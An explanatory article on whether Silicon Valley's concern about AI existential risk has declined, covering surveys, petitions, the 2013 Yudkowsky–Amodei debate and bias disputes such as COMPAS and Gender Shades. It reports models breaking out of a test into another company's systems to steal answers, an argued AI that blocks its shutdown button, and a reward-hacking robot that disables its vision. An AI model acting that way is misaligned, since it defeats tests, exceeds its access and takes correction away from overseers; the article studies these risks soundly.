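# Has Silicon Valley become less concerned about AI safety and existential risk?

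## What a decline in concern would look like

Silicon Valley, the technology industry centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, includes many of the frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which train the most capable general AI models. Some of their leaders have warned for years that the technology they are building could lead to catastrophe. According to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), the heads of the top American companies joined hundreds of scientists and industry figures in a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People disagree about whether the industry still takes the danger that seriously.

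Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) describes a rapid decline in concern. ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in disaster.) It appeared the week Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left the company, and it describes the people now in charge as accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and think that slowing it down does harm. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, an essay published after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, also suggests that doomers were coming round to a more ordinary view of the technology, though its writer had always thought their fear fanciful.

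In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The industry may have become less afraid in 2024 and more afraid again in 2026, but the evidence from both years could also be accurate if nobody changed their mind. The Axios article was mostly about who held power, and most of the 2026 signers were staff below the most senior level.

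### The terms

Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Such a loss of control could happen without anyone dying. For example, a company might let AI systems design their own successors, with each generation arriving faster than anyone can check it, until people can no longer correct or switch off the result.

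AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. For example, before releasing a model, a company may test whether it can carry out a cyberattack and add safeguards if it can. Within frontier companies, the term mostly refers to catastrophic risk, but a company may also count child protection as "safety", which makes press releases hard to compare.

Alignment is the narrower problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Nolan describes a failure from July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of cybersecurity problems to measure the skill of two models. The models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and stole the answers.

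Present-day harms are those caused by AI already in use, including discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and harm to children. For example, if a bank's loan officers turned down one group more often than others, a model trained on their decisions will probably do the same. AI ethics refers to the research community and company teams that work mainly on such harms, especially bias and discrimination. An AI ethics team might audit the bank's model by comparing how often it turns down each group.

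Finally, p(doom) is half-joking shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% in a September 2026 post reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). *My AI Vibes are Shifting* (Young, 2025) reported a drop from 5% to something like 1%, and stressed that these were rough feelings. Such numbers are hard to compare unless both people have the same outcome and the same date in mind. Someone who shared Hubinger's view of the future, but also counted loss of control and set no deadline, would give a higher number.

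### Whose concern?

"Silicon Valley" and "AI developers" each lump together at least six groups, and outsiders know far more about some of them than others.

Academic machine-learning researchers are by far the best-studied group. AI Impacts, a research group, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times and, according to its *FAQ*, now contacts everyone it can reach who has published in six leading journals and conferences. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) drew 4,260 usable responses from people who had published AI papers. Surveys like these mostly don't represent the people building AI, though readers often assume they do. In the O'Donovan sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and only a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States. Both surveys include company researchers, but only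 those who publish.

The people who train the models and write the code at frontier companies are arguably the group that matters most here, but the evidence about them is thin. It consists largely of petitions, resignations, social media posts and conversations with a few journalists. One journalist, Jasmine Sun, interviewed researchers off the record for an hour each and described the results to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. Almost everyone expected mass job losses, and some thought there was a chance that the technology would kill everyone, but they were building it anyway. These interviews are valuable, but Sun talked to friends, acquaintances and strangers rather than a random sample, and people who sign petitions are also self-selected.

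Any measure of concern needs to separate safety staff from their colleagues. Many safety staff took the job because they were worried, so their worry is little evidence of how the rest of the company feels. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gathered the views of 59 leading figures from the wider safety community at a single meeting in February 2026, so it is useful for understanding that community but not much help in understanding anyone else.

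Company leaders talk about AI risk constantly, but nobody seems to have surveyed them as a group, so the evidence of their views is scattered across interviews, essays and signatures. The evidence on investors is mostly anecdotal, which is a problem because the claim in the Axios article was partly about who controlled the money. Most ordinary software developers, who build products on top of AI models or use them to write code, fall outside both of the big researcher surveys because they have never published a research paper.

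### Belief, speech and conduct

Evidence about any of these groups comes in three kinds, and each goes wrong in its own way.

The first is belief, meaning what people think. The clearest sign of a decline would be the same people giving lower answers to the same question a few years apart. Young's drop from 5% to 1% is an example, but only for one person. The next best evidence would be lower answers from a new sample of the same population. AI Impacts has kept its survey wording almost identical since 2016 to allow this comparison.

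Comparing different surveys is much riskier. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers in 2024 what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. These findings are compatible, because a person can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Much of the difference between that majority and the 3% from 2024 could come from the change of question rather than a sharp rise in concern.

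Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a lightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers. The surveys also differed in date and answer format, but a large part of the gap is most likely due to the audience, since people who attend an event on AI catastrophe tend to be worried about it already.

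Sceptics can drop out of a survey in the same way. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a write-up of a much older survey about when human-level AI might arrive, includes a reply from a conference speaker who refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". The researchers then followed up with 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. Those gave no sign that the missing respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle much.

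AI Impacts has a better defence on this point, because its invitation doesn't mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the whole sample. Bias also matters less for the trend than for the level, since a bias that stays the same from one round to the next largely drops out of the comparison. The bias may have changed in 2023, when AI Impacts widened its pool from two publication venues to six, although the answers on existential risk came out similar.

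Public speech is far easier to collect. A decline in concern would mean the same speakers warning similar audiences less often or in milder words. But speakers adjust to their audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reprinted by Zeteo that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press and express fear in private. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, which gives worried young engineers a reason to keep quiet. Even among people willing to sign the July 2026 statement, 267 of the first 1,134 withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

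AI companies also have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Sun's editors almost always ask whether claims about AI's abilities are just marketing, while Coxon insisted that the fear is not a stunt. It is reasonable to suspect companies of either overstating or understating their concern, so a change in tone is weak evidence of a change of mind. A chief executive who signed the extinction statement in 2023 and spent 2025 talking about economic growth may or may not have changed their beliefs.

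A decline in the companies' conduct would show up as fewer people or less computing power for safety work, shorter testing before release, or a weaker safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety or how many people work on it, so outsiders rely on the documents that are public. By 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. But checking whether a company follows its framework usually takes inside information.

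Competition also makes a company's conduct a poor guide to its beliefs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a standard problem in game theory. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but it gains by carrying on whatever the others do. A company whose staff fear AI might therefore race just as hard as one whose staff are unworried. The 2024 Axios article noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could still sound like a doomer or an ethicist but acted like an accelerationist.

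### When the workforce grows

A group's average view can change because people join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. This is called a composition effect, and an invented example shows how large it can be.

A hypothetical company has 100 employees, 40 of whom are seriously worried about existential risk. Over the next few years it hires 900 more people, of whom 160, or about 18%, are worried. The original 100 all stay and keep their views. The share of employees who are worried falls from 40% to 20%, while their number rises from 40 to 200.

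Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees are worried about existential risk. If the company then hires many people, a smaller proportion of whom are worried, a staff poll would show a sharp fall in the share who are concerned, while a count of petition signatures might well show a sharp rise in their number. Nobody would have changed their mind. Departures can also lower the share without any change of opinion. If 20 of the original 40 had resigned in protest before any hiring began, it would have fallen from 40% to 25%. Similarly, Sutskever's exit from OpenAI changed the balance of views at the top of the company, but by itself it is not evidence that anyone had become less afraid.

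But if the 40 worried people could once block a release and the 200 can't, the company has become less cautious, even if every one of them is as worried as before. The share of employees who are worried is a better guide to how a company will behave than the number, and who holds the senior jobs matters most. Finding out whether people have changed their minds requires following the same individuals over time.

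The same caution applies to the 2026 signatures. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that early signers made up about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other 96% include people who disagreed, people who were afraid to sign and, presumably, people who never read the letter.

### One worry need not displace another

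People often treat concern about existential risk as a rival of concern about present-day harms, as if more of one had to mean less of the other. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that the preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. They have a point where time is limited, since a Senate hearing lasts only so many hours and an official who spends the year on rules for superintelligence isn't working on rules for hiring software.

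But much of what goes into concern isn't fixed, since budgets grow, new people arrive with new interests, and one person can have several worries at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks separately, from familiar harms to unprecedented ones. The experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is well short of extinction, so the survey didn't measure p(doom), but it does show that experts will rate many risks as serious when they are free to do so.

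A question about which harm worries people most makes the harms compete, because respondents can choose only one. In the O'Donovan survey, 3% chose existential risk, 4.5% chose bias and 4% chose privacy. These low shares don't show that AI researchers are unconcerned about any of the three.

The two concerns can also decline together. According to the 2024 Axios account, the accelerationists had beaten both camps, and most of the ethicists who once worked alongside engineers at the leading companies had been pushed aside or had quit in protest. So if attention to child safety or misinformation rises while talk of extinction fades, that doesn't establish that one replaced the other. Showing that would require evidence that a company moved staff or money from catastrophic risk to present-day harms, or that an official dropped the first subject to make room for the second.

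## How extinction risk became a Silicon Valley concern, 2000 to 2017

The fear that AI could wipe out humanity reached Silicon Valley from outside the technology companies. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Within a few years he decided that it would probably be disastrous unless somebody worked out how to give it the right goals, and that almost nobody was trying to do so.

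His institute ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, that attracted investors as well as people worried about AI. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in 1843 magazine, describes a talk on human-level AI that Demis Hassabis gave in San Francisco in August 2010, around the time he was starting the AI company DeepMind. The investor Peter Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of fear. He had told the 2009 summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the new technology taking too long to arrive.

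### The core argument

In October 2013 Yudkowsky spent several hours defending his views to three sympathetic doubters, and MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript. One of them was Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, who now runs Anthropic.

The argument starts with an AI that picks whichever action best serves its goal. Its programmers can't inspect that goal directly, so they judge it by watching what the AI does. Suppose they want it to make people happy, and in thousands of tests it does. But its real goal is to produce smiles, and so far it could only do that by making people happy. Once the AI is powerful enough to make smiles directly, it covers the world in smiley faces. Yudkowsky stressed that this AI would understand the difference between a smile and happiness perfectly well, and that it was the programmers who would have misunderstood its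 goal.

Greater intelligence wouldn't correct the mistake. An AI that believes things fall upward will soon make bad predictions and have a reason to change its mind, but no observation will give an AI whose goal is smiles a reason to change that goal.

The programmers would presumably try to switch it off. Yudkowsky's example was an AI whose only goal was to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks. If someone presses its shutdown button, the stack will be shorter, so the AI has a reason to put a hand in front of the button. It doesn't need to hate anyone or fear death to do this. Almost any other goal would give an AI the same reason, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it stays on. People could overpower a weak AI that behaved like this, but perhaps not one far more capable than they are.

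Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford, suggested fixing this by letting the AI build the tallest stack it can, under a strict rule that it shut down whenever it gets the signal. But an AI could obey that rule and still stop anyone from sending the signal. Steinhardt agreed that it would, and neither of them had a solution.

Much of the argument's urgency depended on the further claim that AI would jump from below human level to far above it. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if AI disasters were going to grow gradually, because people could learn from the small ones.

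Amodei accepted that an AI could in principle pursue a pointless goal with great skill, but doubted that one would arise the way Yudkowsky described. He thought an AI that had worked out in detail what makes people smile, yet had such a crude goal, would be very strangely designed. He also suspected that many potentially dangerous AIs would misunderstand the world and fail before they could do much damage. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements, he and Steinhardt thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions, while Yudkowsky expected that state to be opaque at first.

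*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites this conversation as evidence that Amodei was concerned long before he had an AI company. The conversation does show that he took the question seriously, but he spent most of it doubting MIRI's scenarios.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky recalled looking for a present-day example for a book chapter on machine ethics. He had guessed that a bank's neural network might reject people with typically Black names even if the bank had barred it from considering race. Something like that later happened, he said. He considered it a crude case, but it came from the same habit that worried him about superhuman AI, getting a system to work first and asking how it worked later.

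### The argument finds an audience

*Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought these ideas to far more people. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it favourably in an academic journal. Well-known figures began to repeat its message, and *Superintelligence FAQ* collects several of their statements. Elon Musk called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat", Bill Gates said he didn't understand why some people were unconcerned, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, warned of "species-ending problems".

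Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, praised the book in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from February 2015. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more likely disaster, but that it probably wouldn't kill everyone. He closely followed Bostrom and Yudkowsky in arguing that an AI might destroy people out of indifference, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Altman guessed that such an AI was still some way off, but said nobody could be confident whether it would take ten years or a hundred.

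In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brought AI researchers together with people worried about extinction at a conference in Puerto Rico. The open letter that came out of it called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed, including the founders of DeepMind. The letter mentioned avoiding "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, so a researcher could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, signed it even though he thought the extinction scenarios were far-fetched.

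### What the founders did about it

In a 2011 interview, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said that human extinction would probably happen eventually, and he called AI the "number 1 risk" (quoted in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*).

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $500 million, it agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology, according to two people familiar with the deal (Efrati 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*). DeepMind had asked for the board, so its founders' worries apparently affected the terms of the sale. It is much harder to tell whether the board affected anything afterwards. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it and what it discussed. The only on-the-record answer came from Hassabis, who said in January 2016 that the board had convened, was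 "progressing very well" and was internal.

OpenAI's origins are better documented, because a lawsuit between Musk and Altman put many of their early emails into the public record, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles them. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

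In November he proposed by email that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI has since published its copy of the email. But the public announcement in December was much milder than the blog post Altman had written ten months earlier. OpenAI (2015) described the organization as a nonprofit that didn't need to make money for investors, and said only that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". It didn't mention extinction or the proposed bylaw.

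MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's launch announcement as wanting AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". A 2026 copy of the announcement omits the word "safely", though the omission could have a mundane explanation.

Musk now describes OpenAI as a response to Google's indifference to AI's dangers. He testified in 2026 that Google co-founder Larry Page had said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk also said that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). He gave this testimony while suing his former partners, and lawyers at the trial disputed how much AI safety had mattered to him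 (Arab News, *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*).

The emails suggest that it did matter, but that he was at least as worried about who would build powerful AI first. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won. Altman also worried about concentrated power. In an interview quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, he argued that many AIs could keep a bad one in check, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, objected that this treated superhuman AI as a tool that somebody would "use", and that distributing such an AI widely would be no protection if nobody could control it.

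In January 2016 someone emailed Musk similar objections. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the technology got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

OpenAI's founders believed that AI could end the world, and that fear was one reason they started another company to develop it in 2015, with $1 billion in pledges. The race between AI companies began when their leaders were most outspoken about the danger, so today's race is not by itself proof that they have stopped worrying.

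### From extinction to engineering

In January 2014 Steinhardt told MIRI that he would present the problem differently to other researchers. As MIRI (2014) paraphrased him, he would point to the bad outcomes of poorly engineered systems, note that people were increasingly relying on autonomous systems, and ask how to avoid unacceptable software errors.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Steinhardt and Amodei wrote with four colleagues in 2016, took much the same approach. It dealt with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers didn't intend, and used a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its vision. A robot that learned its job in an office might behave dangerously in a factory.

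Much of this repeated the 2013 argument at a smaller scale. The robot that closes its eyes takes an easy shortcut that meets the literal terms of its goal, as does the AI that makes smiley faces. The move from office to factory is a smaller version of the change that worried Yudkowsky, in which an AI behaves well in testing and then faces very different conditions. But researchers could build these robots in simulation, measure how often they failed and publish the results.

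By mid-2017 Amodei was working at OpenAI. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he said that the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems, and that people can work on it like any other area of machine learning. This approach made safety a respectable subject for researchers who would have avoided a paper about extinction. It also made concern about extinction harder to measure, since someone who publishes on cleaning robots may be trying to prevent a catastrophe or may only want robots that don't break things.

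### The sceptics

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made the best-known objection in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. He saw no productive way to work on the problem so early, and he thought it distracted from a nearer one, the loss of jobs to automation. In his blog post, Altman called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger and then dismiss it as too far off. *Concrete Problems* was probably a better answer to Ng, because it listed problems that people could work on immediately.

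LeCun objected to the argument itself. He said people seek power because evolution gave them the drive, and a machine wouldn't have that drive unless somebody built it in. This is a good reply to films about robot uprisings, but it doesn't address the example of the stack of red blocks, where the AI resists shutdown only because shutdown would interfere with its task. LeCun could still be right if engineers notice such behaviour early and correct it, as they do with other faulty machines. Whether they can depends largely on how suddenly AI improves, the same point on which Yudkowsky said he could be more hopeful.

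Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but he also had arguments. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which describes a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg, with LeCun present, tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". He said that disasters from disease and violence were far more likely, and that AI could help doctors, for example by diagnosing skin cancer from a phone. Musk replied through an aide that it would be foolish to assume such a powerful technology had only benefits.

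In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked fellows of the main American scientific society for AI when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, two-thirds said it would take more than 25 years, and a quarter said never. Etzioni concluded that experts didn't see it as a threat. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

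### How many people were worried?

By 2017 people in the field could discuss extinction openly. At a second Future of Life Institute conference that January, at Asilomar in California, attendees adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. One was that efforts to plan for and reduce "catastrophic or existential risks" should be in proportion to their expected impact. Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun all signed the principles, which were not binding. LeCun was a sceptic, so his signature suggests that the principles were easy to agree with.

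The typical AI researcher seems to have thought the risk was real but small. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The heads of the biggest companies were mostly unworried, if the accounts of Page and Zuckerberg are accurate. Strong concern was concentrated among the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, a few rich backers and some very small nonprofits. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, and Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute was huge by the field's standards.

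A later survey of "the industry" could therefore find little concern at a company like Facebook even if nobody there had become less concerned. Even at OpenAI, few people worked on safety. Amodei said in July 2017 that its safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who presented executives with ideas for avoiding a catastrophic arms race, such as a coalition of AI companies. Hedley later told the New Yorker, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

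## The turn toward bias and discrimination, 2016 to 2022

In 2017 very few people worked on AI safety, and most of the public argument about AI was about bias and discrimination. Lenders, employers and courts were already using software to help decide who got a loan, a job or bail, and journalists and researchers had begun to show that it treated some groups worse than others. Within a few years the big technology companies discussed this danger more readily than any other.

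### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case involved COMPAS, a program that predicts whether someone accused of a crime will commit another. In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, accused it of bias against Black defendants. COMPAS scored each defendant from 1 to 10 using their answers to a questionnaire. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to keep in jail before trial.

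ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched two years of scores, obtained through a public records request, to later criminal records. It treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for minor matters such as traffic tickets.

They could follow 7,214 people for the full two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 48% of the white defendants low risk, compared with 28% of the Black ones. So it was more likely to overestimate the risk for Black defendants and to underestimate it for white ones.

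In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS and now trades as equivant, "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued that a given rating meant the same thing for everyone. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of the Black defendants rated higher risk reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants with that rating. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the scores predicted differently by race. ProPublica accepted that the ratings were right about equally often for both groups, but replied that the wrong ones still fell much more heavily on Black defendants.

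The two sides mostly agreed on these figures. They disagreed about which of them measured fairness.

### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Suppose a court scores 200 people from each of two groups on their risk of reoffending. In Group A, 100 people will reoffend, compared with 40 in Group B. The score correctly flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both.

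| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't | 100 | 160 |
| Rated high risk, and reoffend | 80 | 32 |
| Rated high risk, but don't reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 20% | 5% |

Northpointe would call the score fair based on the fifth row, but ProPublica's reporters would point out that, in the last row, a harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as one in Group B.

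The court could even out the last row by rating more people in Group B high risk. To reach 20%, it would have to wrongly flag 32 people there instead of 8. Then only half of Group B's high-risk ratings would be right, compared with 80% of Group A's, so the ratings would no longer be fair in Northpointe's sense. Or the court could flag fewer people in Group A. To reach 5% while keeping the ratings 80% reliable, it could flag just 25 people, 20 of them correctly, and would miss 80 of the 100 who will reoffend.

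Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from a simple formula:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that are right, FNR is the share of reoffenders the score misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. The formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for Group B. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly.

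In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so Northpointe couldn't have equalised the error rates without giving up the property it was defending. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores with many levels.

The formula can't determine which kind of fairness a court should want. Chouldechova stressed that fairness is an ethical idea, not a statistical one, and that the harm from a score depends largely on what happens to the people who score high. If a court gave everyone rated higher risk an extra year in jail, then at the error rates the reporters found, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who were not going to reoffend. If a high score led to help finding work instead, the same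 errors would do much less harm.

The base rates count arrests, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A score that predicts arrests accurately will then pass that bias on to the court.

### Gender Shades

COMPAS wasn't a Silicon Valley product, but the next influential study examined software from some of the industry's biggest companies. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces in photos as male or female.

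They first needed better photos. In two existing collections that researchers used for such tests, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. So they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and a wide range of skin tones between them. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the top three grades "lighter" and the bottom three "darker". These were the error rates:

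| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

IBM could have advertised its product as 88% accurate without customers knowing that it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Poor photos from the African parliaments might have explained some of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistently good and included people of many skin tones. They found the same pattern, and every mistake that Microsoft's software made on the South African photos was on a darker-skinned woman.

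The test was limited because it measured how well programs guessed someone's sex, while police want face recognition to identify people. But a large US government test in 2019 found that many face recognition programs also produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

Companies could accept this problem much more easily than the one with COMPAS, because no theorem ruled out a fix and fixing it would make their products work for more customers. By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions that cut error rates for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Public embarrassment seems to have worked mainly on the companies that the study named, since Amazon, which the original study hadn't tested, still got 31% of darker-skinned women wrong that month.

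### Principles, tools and a very short-lived council

Companies were making broader promises by then. The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) lists many of them. Microsoft published ethical principles for AI in January 2018, beginning with fairness. That May, Facebook announced Fairness Flow, a tool for finding bias. In March 2019, Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million research programme on fairness with the US National Science Foundation.

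IBM built a free toolkit, which Bellamy, Dey and colleagues presented in *AI Fairness 360* (2018) as a way to bring fairness research into industrial uses such as mortgage lending and hiring. A developer picks a measure of unfairness, such as the gap between two groups' false positive rates, and the toolkit calculates it. The toolkit also includes algorithms that try to shrink the gap by adjusting the data or the model. The developer still has to decide which measure matters, the question that divided Northpointe and its critics. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), IBM itself says the toolkit suits only a narrow class of problems, where software allocates something or assesses risk and the groups to protect are well defined. A bank could use it on loan decisions, but it wouldn't be much help with a chatbot.

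Companies also hired researchers to study these harms. Timnit Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when she and Joy Buolamwini published their criticism of Microsoft's software. Google then hired Gebru to co-lead an AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell.

Google's own principles came out of a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme in which the company was helping to analyse drone footage with AI. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). The letter was mostly about weapons, but the employees also mentioned bias, warning that Google was struggling to keep the public's trust "amid growing fears of biased and weaponized AI" (extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose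 development of machine-learning software*).

On June 1 an executive reportedly told staff that Google wouldn't renew the contract. Six days later Google published seven principles for its work on AI. The second was to avoid "creating or reinforcing unfair bias", and the third was to build and test AI for safety, following best practices in AI safety research. The company also promised not to develop AI for weapons. It said its AI would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control" but didn't mention extinction.

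In March 2019 Google tried to add outside oversight. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight people who would discuss questions such as facial recognition and fairness. One was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Employees published a letter demanding her removal over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views (Fortune, 2019), and nearly 2,500 of them signed a petition against her (Common Dreams, 2019). MIT Technology Review noted that another member, Dyan Gibbens, was also controversial because she ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. Google scrapped the council nine days after announcing it.

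### Was it for show?

That same month the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused the industry of "ethics washing". In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he said technology firms were paying for academic work on ethics to seem to be acting and to delay real regulation.

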